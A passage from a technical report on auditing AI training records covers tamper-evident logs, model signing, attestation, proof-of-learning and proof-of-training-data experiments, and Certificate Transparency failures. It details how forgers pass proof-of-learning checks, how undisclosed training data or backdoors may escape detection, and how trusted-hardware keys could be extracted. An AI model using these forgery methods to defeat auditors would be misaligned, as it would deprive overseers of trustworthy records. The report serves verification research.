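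Trackers, however, are ordinary databases designed for convenience. A Weights & Biases user with the right permissions can change the stored configuration of a finished run, and MLflow users can delete runs and alter their labels. These functions let researchers correct mistakes and remove failed experiments. A tracker also holds only what the training code sends it, so it may have the learning rate for every step but nothing about the template that assembled the graders' inputs.

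A developer can fix the first weakness with little effort by exporting each run's record every hour and entering its hash in an append-only log. Researchers could still tidy the tracker, and an auditor could compare the tidied version with the exports. Someone has to decide before the run to include the grader template in the record.

### Build statements

In-toto is an open format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies one or more files by hash and attaches a claim to them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a claim about how a file was built. Applied to a checkpoint, such a statement might contain the following:

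```
subject      checkpoint at step 41,000 (hash)
builder      training service, cluster 3
parameters   resolved configuration (hash)
inputs       code commit, container digest, data manifest, previous checkpoint
signature    key of the training service
```

Because each statement names the previous checkpoint, an auditor could work back from the released weights to the start of the run.

SLSA's lowest build level requires only that a provenance statement exist. At the second level, a hosted build service generates and signs the statement. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it runs. In a training job, this prevents both the researchers who write that code and the model, which may run programs inside the job, from signing a false statement.

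Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move trust from the file to whoever attests to it. They describe an attack in early 2026 on LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models, in which intruders took over part of its release pipeline and published a version that stole passwords and keys. An intruder who controls a pipeline can put valid signatures on malicious files. In the training example, the developer owns the training service, so it could put valid signatures on false records without breaking in.

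They also say that these formats cannot represent the lineage of AI models, which may have several parents and come from several organisations. That seems too strong, since the list of inputs in an SLSA statement can name several parents. The harder problem is that nobody can check the statement by repeating the training and comparing hashes. They propose dividing the pipeline so that an auditor can rerun the steps that repeat exactly, such as cleaning data and converting formats, and rely on signed statements only for the training itself. However, Liu and Tsai's results suggest that even a format conversion repeats exactly only if somebody has recorded the environment.

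### Signing model files

A released model usually consists of many files. The Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers them with a single signature. The signing program hashes every file, puts the hashes in a manifest in the in-toto format and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so the method works for any model format.

Many signers use Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to guard a secret key for years. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate for a new key, valid for about ten minutes. After signing, the signer submits the hash, certificate and signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public append-only log, which returns an inclusion proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues used this method to sign the files of Llama-3.1-405B, which total about 2.3 terabytes. Hashing took 32 minutes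 on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and the remaining steps took less than a second.

For a training record, Sigstore's main benefit is a date from an outside party, because the developer does not operate Rekor. But the log is public, so competitors could count a company's checkpoints and see who signed them. A private log avoids this but then needs outside witnesses to provide independence.

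*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties. An integrity claim is that the model has a certain hash, and a provenance claim is that a certain process produced it from certain inputs. Every claim carries the condition "as attested by identity A". The claim about graders concerns provenance, but most model signatures today cover only integrity. The specification allows a signature bundle to include optional metadata such as the training configuration, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

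The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which protects customers against corrupted downloads but would not help an auditor connect the published weights to a particular run. For that, the developer would have to sign each checkpoint when the training program saves it.

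The Coalition for Secure AI expects customers to trust a signer less if it turns out to have lied. This may deter publishers from lying on a site with thousands of competitors. An auditor examining one developer has to find the lie first, and the signature doesn't help with that.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs models during upload to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, and ties each signature to the uploader's account. Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists model signing and a tool that validates models before they run, both as early features for customers to test.

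IBM released signed versions of its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, reports IBM's claim that they were the first in the world to be both signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had already been signing models for half a year, so the claim can be true only of the combination. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing experimental. Its instructions use Sigstore for models up to version 4.2 and conventional certificates from version 5.0. The newer check does not appear to consult Sigstore's public log, so it would confirm who signed a model but would not provide independent evidence of when.

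Few other publishers seem to have followed. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older commit-signing feature. According to the abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a June 2026 talk at DevConf.CZ, engineers sign container images but "almost never" AI models.

The known adopters of signing all release models for download, and signing protects the people who download them. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers would be signing its internal checkpoints for auditors, and so far it has had little reason to do so.

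### An audit trail that includes decisions

None of these tools records who allowed a change and why. Ojewale and colleagues published a design in January 2026 that puts technical events and human decisions in one file. Small pieces of software called emitters write an entry when an event occurs. Training software emits events such as `FineTuneStart`, `EpochEnd`, `Evaluation` and `CheckpointSaved`. Other events mark a dataset registration, a deployment or an incident.

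People write three further kinds of entry. An approval permits something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model. A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control, within stated limits of time or scope. An attestation is a statement about, for example, licensing or whether testing is complete. Each entry names the responsible person, the reason, the model or dataset concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents. For example, a waiver that let graders see the transcript for a researcher's two-day experiment would give the dates and the person who agreed to it.

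Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library as a proof of concept. It appends each event to a text file as one line containing a time, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and the SHA-256 hashes that link it to the previous line. A checking function recomputes this hash chain and reports the first line that does not match. The library connects to Hugging Face's standard training software with a few lines of code, and a command-line program prompts staff for approvals and waivers. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but publish no timings.

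The library targets fine-tuning and later stages, and it captures a short list of settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, random seed and output directory. The list omits graders and reward signals. The library also has no event for a change of settings during training, although it has one for changes to a deployed system. A team could add the missing settings and event fairly easily. It could also borrow the idea of profiles, which are extra rules for particular contexts. One example profile requires an approval before any deployment, and a training profile could require one before any change to a grader's inputs.

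Ojewale and colleagues' library cannot by itself show that a trail is intact, because whoever holds the file can change it and recompute the chain, or cut off its end. Their claim that replaying the chain shows that nobody has altered or truncated the trail is therefore too strong for the library alone. They leave signatures to stronger deployments and mention outside timestamping as an option. A developer would need both before an outsider could rely on the file.

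### What is cheap to commit to and costly to keep

Assume a model with one trillion parameters. During training, each parameter takes up four bytes for the weight and eight for the optimizer state, so a full checkpoint is 12 terabytes. (The two-byte weights in the earlier example are the compact form that developers use for a finished model.) A program that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them:

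```
checkpoints:  2,160 × 12 TB     = 25,920 TB, or about 26 PB
hashes:       2,160 × 32 bytes  = 69,120 bytes, or about 69 KB
```

The hashes would fit in a short e-mail, but computing them takes some planning. At the speed that Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-405B, one machine would need almost three hours to hash a 12-terabyte checkpoint, and a new checkpoint would arrive every hour. But saving is slower than hashing, and in their tests writing a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes while hashing it took 13. A developer that saves 12 terabytes an hour must therefore already spread the saving over many machines, and each machine can hash the part it saves. With a thousand machines, each part is 12 gigabytes, which takes about a second to hash if it is still in memory.

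The next table assumes a storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies charge for ordinary storage. The quantities are guesses, except for the episodes and checkpoints.

| Record | Assumed quantity | Size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved configurations | 10,000 versions of 100 KB | 1 GB | $0.02 |
| Container images | 20 images of 20 GB | 400 GB | $8 |
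| Graded episodes and grader inputs | 10 trillion tokens, stored twice | 80 TB | $1,600 |
| Checkpoints, two a day | 180 × 12 TB | 2.2 PB | $43,000 |
| Checkpoints, hourly | 2,160 × 12 TB | 26 PB | $518,000 |

Storing hourly checkpoints would cost about $6 million a year. Archive storage can be about twenty times cheaper, or about $300,000 a year, though files may take many hours to retrieve. The archive price is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but developers have little reason to pay it for files they never expect to open. Most of the evidence about graders is in the first three rows, which together cost less than $20,000 a year at the ordinary price.

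A developer could log a hash of every hourly checkpoint but keep only a sample of the checkpoints. Each day, after the developer has logged 24 hashes, an outside party could pick one hour at random, and the developer would keep the checkpoints from the start and end of that hour. This would take about a twelfth of the space needed to keep them all. An auditor who replays the hour from the first checkpoint will get slightly different weights, so they need the second checkpoint itself for comparison. Its hash would show only whether the two files are identical, not whether they are close.

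## Experiments that check a training record against the model

When an auditor replays part of a training run, a small gap between the replayed and recorded weights could come from hardware noise or from training data that the developer left out of the record. Since 2021, researchers have tested ways to tell these causes apart, mostly on small models. They check whether a training transcript, the ordered set of data, settings, seeds and checkpoints, could have produced the weights that a developer presents.

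An append-only log does not prove that the training it records was carried out correctly. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pricing training data that includes a hash-chained training ledger, and states that the ledger establishes only the integrity of the record.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over stolen models. The owner keeps a record of how the weights were trained, which a thief who copies only the final weights would not have. The owner saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, which examples the model was trained on at each step and a hash of those examples.

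To check this record, an auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k training steps with the recorded examples, and measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting weights and those in the next recorded checkpoint. This segment of the record passes if the distance is below a tolerance that allows for hardware noise. The auditor also tests whether the weights in the record's first checkpoint look like random draws from the stated distribution, to prevent anyone from starting a record with a finished model.

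Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each run lasted 78,000 steps. Their baseline was the distance between two models trained independently by the same method.

Repeating the whole ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 0.955, where 1 is the distance between two unrelated models. Restarting from the recorded weights at every step gave an error of about 0.001. Small differences accumulate, so an auditor has to restart from recorded checkpoints fairly often. One checkpoint for each pass through the data, or about every 390 steps, kept the error well below 1. Software settings that force deterministic arithmetic cut the whole-run error to 0.569 for ResNet-20,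 but they slowed training considerably, reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point and did not help with ResNet-50.

To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the auditor replay only the largest weight changes in each pass, because they expected a forged record to contain large jumps. Replaying one segment of 100 steps in each pass takes about a quarter of the computation used in the original training. They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model, but other researchers soon found ways to do it with much less.

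### Records that pass without training

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how a forger who has the final weights and the training data can work backwards to fake a training record. The forger draws random numbers from the permitted distribution and assigns them in order of size, so that the largest go where the final weights are largest. These starting weights pass the statistical test and are as close as possible to the final weights. The forger then fills the gap with evenly spaced checkpoints, each within the tolerance of the one before, and alters the training pictures slightly until training on them barely changes the weights. When an auditor replays a segment, the weights stay close to its first checkpoint, which is within tolerance of the next, so the segment passes.

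Zhang and colleagues tested this on the same two models and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photo dataset. On CIFAR-10, their faster version succeeded with about 1,000 to 6,000 forged steps, compared with 78,000 steps in the honest run. With fewer forged steps, the errors exceeded those of an honest record, and with more, the forgery took longer than honest training. The altered pictures looked unchanged.

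In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including all seven people who wrote the original proposal, found that this attack worked only if the auditor allowed long segments and a generous tolerance. They then described a simpler attack that did not depend on those choices, in which the forger leaves the data alone and records a learning rate close to zero. Suppose the forged starting point is at distance 1 from the final weights and the forger inserts 199 evenly spaced checkpoints between them, each 0.005 from the next. With a learning rate near zero, the replay barely moves from each checkpoint and misses the next by about 0.005. Fang and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.008 in their tests, so every segment would pass. Each forged step takes less computation than running the model once on a batch of data.

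They also exploited the rule that auditors replay the largest changes. Their forger computed five genuine updates per pass with a high learning rate and interpolated the rest, so an auditor who replayed the five largest changes always picked the genuine ones.

An auditor reading the settings would probably notice a learning rate near zero, but Zhang and colleagues kept updates small at an ordinary learning rate by altering the pictures. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust check of this kind without a better understanding of deep learning optimization. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making such checks robust against forgers and scaling them to the computation of large general-purpose models as unsolved problems.

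A developer can forge its own training record more easily than a thief can, because it has the real checkpoints and a large cluster, and it may only want to change the list of data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls a training log forgeable if someone can replace its data points with others while the model updates stay almost identical. With a forgeable log, a company that trained on a collection of books could list other texts instead and keep its real checkpoints. Researchers have forged such logs for small neural networks.

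### Weight snapshots from the chips

All these checks start from a record that the developer chooses to present, so a developer could train a second, undisclosed model on the forbidden data and present an honest record of the first. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes collecting evidence from the hardware instead, to let governments verify that companies and other governments follow agreed rules on large training runs.

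In one proposed design, the firmware of each specialised AI chip occasionally logs a copy of the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer stores the training transcript of every model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce the transcript that explains each logged snapshot. The two sides then use a method like proof-of-learning to check that training from this transcript would have produced the snapshot. The developer mostly hands over hashes, and the joint check takes place under secure conditions. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could hide a stock of unmonitored ones.

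This scheme would test whether a record is complete, which a log kept by the developer cannot do alone. A snapshot that matches no declared run would reveal that a run is missing from the record. But Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design that depends on several unsolved problems, including a version of the problem that Fang and colleagues had just shown to be hard. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and the scheme does not cover small runs.

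### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied how to verify training transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They assumed a stronger opponent than Jia and colleagues did, one willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original training.

Their first defence fixes the order of the data. The developer hashes every document and then hashes all those results together:

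```
seed = hash( hash(d1) ‖ hash(d2) ‖ … ‖ r )
```

Here d1, d2 and so on are the documents, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of training. If the developer later replaces a document, the seed changes and produces an unrelated order, so the recorded checkpoints no longer fit the claimed order. This also blocks forgery with the altered pictures of Zhang and colleagues, because a forger has to fix the data before knowing which weights the model will have when it trains on each example.

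An auditor can test whether checkpoints fit a claimed order because, for a short time after training on a text, a language model predicts that text better than comparable text it has not seen. This advantage peaks at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained the text, then slowly fades. The auditor can therefore sample 1% of the texts from each segment and check whether the advantage peaks at that checkpoint. If the developer invented the checkpoint, there is no peak. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

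Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The memory effect was clearer in the larger models. They then faked checkpoints by interpolating between two real ones, choosing points that made the loss curve look normal, but these checkpoints still failed the memory test. When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the model's memory of earlier segments stopped at the join.

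The near-zero learning rate should also fail, because Choi and colleagues judge a replayed segment by its relative error, which is the distance between the replayed and recorded endpoints divided by the average distance that the two versions moved. In the example above, the recorded version moved 0.005 and the replayed version did not move, so the endpoints are 0.005 apart and the average distance moved is 0.0025. The relative error is therefore 2, the highest possible value.

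Hidden additions are harder to catch because the auditor cannot test for memory of a text that the developer has not disclosed. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to one segment, or 5% of computer code from another source. The memory test did not detect these additions, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay confirmed the discrepancy. They say that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off). The method would therefore be little help to an auditor checking whether a certain collection of books was in the training data, unless the collection was a large part of some segment.

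### Exact replay on different chips

An exact replay would be a stronger check than one that tolerates small differences, which a forger could exploit. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, showed how to replay training exactly on a different type of chip. Different types of chip normally give slightly different results because they add numbers in different orders and round after every addition.

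The method computes in high precision and rounds to a lower precision after each operation, which removes most of the differences between the developer's and the auditor's results. Differences can remain when a value is near the halfway point between two rounded values. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, if the developer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the results are 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs "down" for this value, and the auditor rounds down too. The developer logs the direction only for values near the halfway point, because copying it elsewhere can cause errors. If the developer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3 without help, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 2.

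Srivastava and colleagues fully trained ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights) on three types of NVIDIA chip, and the results were identical in every bit at 32-bit precision. They estimate that the method of Jia and colleagues, with weights compared at every step, would need over 140 times as much storage and still leave some statistical error.

Identical results also make disputes efficient to settle. The developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree over the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots match, the auditor accepts the record. If they differ, the two sides compare the left halves of the trees, move into the left half if it differs and the right half if it does not, and repeat until they reach the first checkpoint that does not match. For the 2,160 hourly checkpoints of the 90-day run described earlier, this takes about 12 comparisons. A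 judge can then repeat the one disputed segment to see who is right, which also prevents the auditor from making an unfounded accusation.

Exact replay would also save storage. In the previous section's sampling scheme, the developer keeps the checkpoints from both ends of each chosen hour. If the replay is exact, the developer can keep only a hash of the second checkpoint.

However, an auditor can't apply the method to a run that is already over, because the original run must use higher precision than the finished weights need and must write the rounding log. The dispute procedure also assumes that the auditor repeats the entire training, which isn't feasible for a frontier model. The tests did not include anything on the scale of a frontier run, which spreads each calculation over thousands of chips.

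### Proofs and sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify the result of a computation without replaying it or seeing its inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that its released weights follow from a committed dataset and configuration, but producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2024 that practical systems had mostly handled very simple models, such as linear and logistic regression. The most demanding example they cite took 22 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier, on 16 images. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than three years. Newer systems are probably faster, but a frontier run would need an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

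A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner interfere. The chip also signs a statement of which program ran, a step called attestation. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for training, has this feature. It slows the computation somewhat, but far less than a mathematical proof would, so it is the more realistic option for large models. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. A developer that suspects nobody will look could try this on chips in its own building, to which it has unlimited physical access.

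Attestation also only identifies the program that ran. If that program passes the model's reasoning to the graders, the chip will still sign a statement about it, and an auditor has to read the code and its settings to notice.

### How many segments to replay

Full replay costs as much as the training, so an auditor will normally replay a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, meaning that the recorded data and settings do not lead from the first checkpoint of the segment to the last. A random draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and k draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

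```
P = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

If 5% of segments are false and the auditor draws 60, the chance of missing every false segment is 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the auditor finds at least one about 95% of the time. The next table gives the number of draws needed for the same chance at other values of f.

| Share of segments that are false | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
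| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that an auditor can draw the same segment more than once. Drawing without repeats takes slightly fewer draws, and far fewer for the smallest fractions, because an auditor never needs more draws than there are segments.

In the 90-day run with 2,160 hourly segments, replaying 60 sampled segments takes about 2.8% of the training computation. That is still two and a half days on a cluster like the developer's, which an auditor is unlikely to have. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run the chosen segment on its own machines with more frequent checkpoints. The auditor would then pick one of the shorter segments and repeat the request until the remaining piece is small enough to replay independently.

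If only one of the 2,160 hours is false, 60 draws have a 2.8% chance of finding it, equal to the share of the run that the auditor replays. Sampling can therefore detect a largely fabricated record, but it is unlikely to catch a single altered stretch.

The 95% figure also requires replay to expose every false segment in the sample. If replay exposes only half of them, this effectively halves f, and 60 draws expose at least one false segment 78% of the time. The developer must also have committed to the whole record before the sample is drawn, because a developer that knows the sample in advance needs to make only those segments genuine.

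*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme for scientists who check each other's models. At the end of each pass through the data, the scientist training the model commits to that pass's checkpoints by recording a Merkle root in a shared ledger. A random value that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will replay. The scientist can delete the checkpoints that the replay does not need, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the paper's tests.

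The experiments covered 2,700 training runs of three small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Some runs were honest. In others, the scientist mislabelled part of the data, reversed the sign of some of the gradients (the adjustments computed from each batch) or skipped part of the training and made up the rest. The verifier replayed 10 segments of 50 steps. The full check, which also included a statistical test of the gradients, caught every run with mislabelled data or reversed signs, because these change every segment. When the scientist had made up 10% of the run, 31% to 47% of the forgeries passed, depending on the model. When 30% was made up, 2% to 4% passed, and at 50% none did. These results roughly agree with the formula, which predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% pass.

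For one model, a small image classifier, 22 of 45 forged runs passed the replay check at the 10% level. In 21 of these, the verifier drew none of the false segments. In the other, the verifier drew a segment in which the scientist had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, but its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues had to set tolerances for this model as high as 0.84 because its chip calculations did not repeat exactly. At that setting, a recorded endpoint could be wrong by most of the distance that the weights moved in the segment and still pass. Exact replay would remove this problem.

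The statistical test alone could not reliably recognise made-up runs. The scientist had copied genuine statistics from earlier in the run and added a little noise, and the detectors did barely better than chance. An auditor should therefore be cautious about treating smooth, plausible training curves as evidence that the training happened.

Checking one run took the verifier 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier first trained a reference model to calibrate the statistics and the tolerance. The replay took less than 1.5 seconds. Developers of frontier models would need another way to calibrate, perhaps by replaying segments of their own runs on the same cluster while an auditor watches.

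Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger commitments or test forgers who adapt to the check, such as those in the attacks of Zhang and Fang. They also found two weaknesses in their design. First, if the ledger reveals a fixed number of draws during training, the scientist can make up everything after the last draw without being caught. The daily draw proposed in the previous section avoids this, because the outside party picks an hour every day until training ends. Second, a scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, the hash of each segment's last checkpoint must match the hash of the next segment's first checkpoint, and the final checkpoint must match the released weights.

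### Reinforcement learning

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, and none included model-generated episodes, a model acting as a grader, or a live tool such as web search. The largest model trained from scratch for these tests had 124 million weights, compared with perhaps a trillion in a frontier model. It would be a large extrapolation from these results to claim that replay can verify a frontier developer's statements about reinforcement learning.

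Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning because the data is unknown in advance. The model generates its training data during training, so the developer cannot hash it beforehand. They describe an extension in which datasets arrive one after another and each gets its own seed before training on it starts. This works only if each dataset is large enough that the developer cannot try different data orders until it finds one that suits it. Memory tests might also be weaker in later training stages, which often use low learning rates, because Choi and colleagues saw the effect these tests measure shrink as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

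An auditor should still be able to replay part of the process. Given the recorded episodes and rewards, the weight update is an ordinary calculation that the auditor could rerun from a checkpoint, as in proof-of-learning. If the developer had changed a recorded reward or removed an episode that the update used, the replay would produce different weights, although hardware noise might hide a small change.

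Generating the episodes is harder to repeat because the model picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities. Even with the same random seed, a tiny difference in arithmetic can change one token and then everything after it. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that their rounding method could help make text generation repeatable, but they did not test this in that work. A weaker check would calculate how probable each recorded episode was under the checkpoint that supposedly wrote it. Text from a very different model should look improbable, but a careful edit might not.

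An auditor cannot replay calls to live tools in the usual sense, because a search engine gives different results a month later and a remote server may have closed. The auditor has to feed the recorded tool responses into the replay instead. Unless the tool's operator kept its own log, the auditor also has to trust that the developer stored those responses correctly.

Replaying the weight updates cannot verify a claim that graders never saw the chain of thought. Each update depends on the scores the graders gave, not on what they read, so the replay would succeed even if every grader had seen the reasoning. To check the claim, the auditor would have to run the graders again on the stored inputs and compare the new scores with the old ones.

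Suppose the developer removed the reasoning from the stored inputs after the event. If an auditor re-graded those inputs, the new scores would tend to differ from the recorded ones where the reasoning had influenced them. But a grader that is itself a language model can also score the same input differently. Assume that it does so in 5% of cases, that it saw the reasoning in 8% of episodes, and that the reasoning changed the score in a tenth of those. The auditor would see about 5.8% disagreement instead of 5%, and would need to re-grade roughly 9,000 episodes to detect the difference reliably, which is a small job. If the grader saw the reasoning in only one episode in 10,000, the same test would take about five billion episodes, probably more than the run contains.

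Attested hardware might help more here than replay. A sealed program that assembles each grader's input could sign a hash of that input as it sends it, and an auditor could inspect that small program's code. This would address the claim directly without repeating any sampling, though it would leave the training itself unproven.

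## Transparency logs and write-once storage in daily operation

A certificate ties a website's domain name to a cryptographic key, and browsers trust it because a company called a certificate authority has signed it. A careless or hacked authority can sign a certificate for a domain whose owner never asked for one. In 2011, hackers used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of these certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack prompted Certificate Transparency, a system that records certificates in public append-only logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two of these logs have issued signed receipts for it. The system provides more than a decade of evidence on how append-only logs behave at scale.

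### Size and cost

According to Cloudflare, its Nimbus2026 log held 5.5 billion entries in mid-July 2026 and was growing by about 610,000 an hour. It was 55 times the size of the 100-million-entry training log assumed earlier and was growing about 13 times as fast. An inclusion proof at that size still needs at most 33 hashes.

Logs of this kind used to be expensive to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the annual cloud bill for the logs of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, at nearly $1 million. Let's Encrypt kept the entries in large databases, and one test log failed when it hit a 16-tebibyte limit. The replacement design stores the tree as small fixed files of 256 entries or hashes each, which any ordinary file store can serve. Feisty Duck reports that the first log of this type costs about $10,000 a year, according to its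 designer. The two figures may cover different amounts of traffic, but either would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer.

A training log should avoid another weakness of the older logs, which returned a signed promise to add each certificate, typically within 24 hours. Several important logs missed that deadline. The newer logs respond only after the submission is in the tree. Training software could likewise wait for a checkpoint's position in the log before treating the checkpoint as recorded.

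### What the logs exposed at Symantec

In September 2015, Google learned that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate appeared in the public logs, where Chrome had required authorities to record all certificates of that class since January.

After an investigation, Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, says that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. It also demanded an outside audit covering, among other things, whether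 Symantec had reasonably protected its internal audit logs from tampering.

Symantec's first count missed more than 2,600 certificates, even though it had full access to its own records. Google did better because it knew which certificates it had ordered. Few people outside a developer know a training run that well. A supplier of task environments could check that its deliveries appear in the log on the right dates, but it couldn't recognise a false entry about graders.

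Transparency logs expose unauthorized certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without permission. Fina logged all twelve, but Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells alerts about unauthorized certificates, noticed only in September 2025, after outsiders reported the problem. Its system did not alert on certificates for numeric addresses, and it had not enabled alerts for all its own domains because there were too many to review. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

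### One flipped bit

On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program run by Andrew Ayer downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log operated by DigiCert, and computed a root hash that did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066 (Ayer 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). DigiCert said that one bit had changed before it signed the root. Ayer checked this by flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until he got a hash that was in the tree.

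DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have had to either find a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is infeasible, or withdraw a root that outsiders already held. Chrome retired the log three weeks later. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence of fault by DigiCert and mentioned hardware errors and cosmic rays as possible causes.

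Swapping a certificate to hide an attack would have set off the same alarm. Here, though, the hashes differed by only one bit, which points overwhelmingly to a fault. The hashes of two different certificates differ in about half of their 256 bits.

An auditor of training records may be unable to tell tampering from a hardware fault. In the earlier example, a file contains 0 if graders cannot see the model's reasoning and 1 if they can, and in the usual text encoding those characters differ by one bit. Suppose the log holds the hash of a 0 and the archived file now contains a 1. The auditor can flip bits until the hash matches, which recovers the 0 and establishes what the developer committed to in March, but cannot tell whether a person or a failing disk changed the file. If the developer has lost the file altogether, its explanation is equally hard to test.

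Accidents can look like other kinds of fraud too. Gable (2022) reports in *Oak 2022* that after a database migration, a Let's Encrypt log served a few entries with timestamps days or weeks later than those of their neighbours. In a training log, an auditor could easily mistake such entries for backfilling.

A break-in may leave a log's hashes intact. In May 2020, DigiCert shut down its CT2 log because intruders might have obtained a key that signed its receipts (DigiCert, 2020). DigiCert did not believe that anyone had misused the key, and an outsider who only recomputed the log's root hashes would probably have seen nothing wrong.

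These failures barely affect websites, because certificates carry receipts from several logs. A developer could do the same by sending each hash to two logs run by different operators. If one log failed, the other would still show what the developer had committed to.

### Logs that operators switch off

Certificate logs are append-only, but their operators don't keep them forever, because browsers no longer need a log once its certificates have expired. On 26 May 2026, DigiCert announced that it would turn off a group of old logs on 4 June. Filippo Valsorda, the engineer behind the newer log design, wanted to archive two of them first, and calculated that this might take a month and a half at DigiCert's download limit. DigiCert postponed the shutdown of those two and raised the limit, and he finished on 8 June (Roos, 2026, *DigiCert*).

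Valsorda began archiving old Certificate Transparency logs because Google, which mirrors many of them, could not do so forever. The sample log in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) has about 91 million entries and compresses to 61 gibibytes, small enough for a memory stick. A training log of similar size would be just as easy to copy. The developer should decide before the run who is responsible for the copy, since an auditor may need it after the log's operator has lost interest in maintaining the original.

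### Software logs

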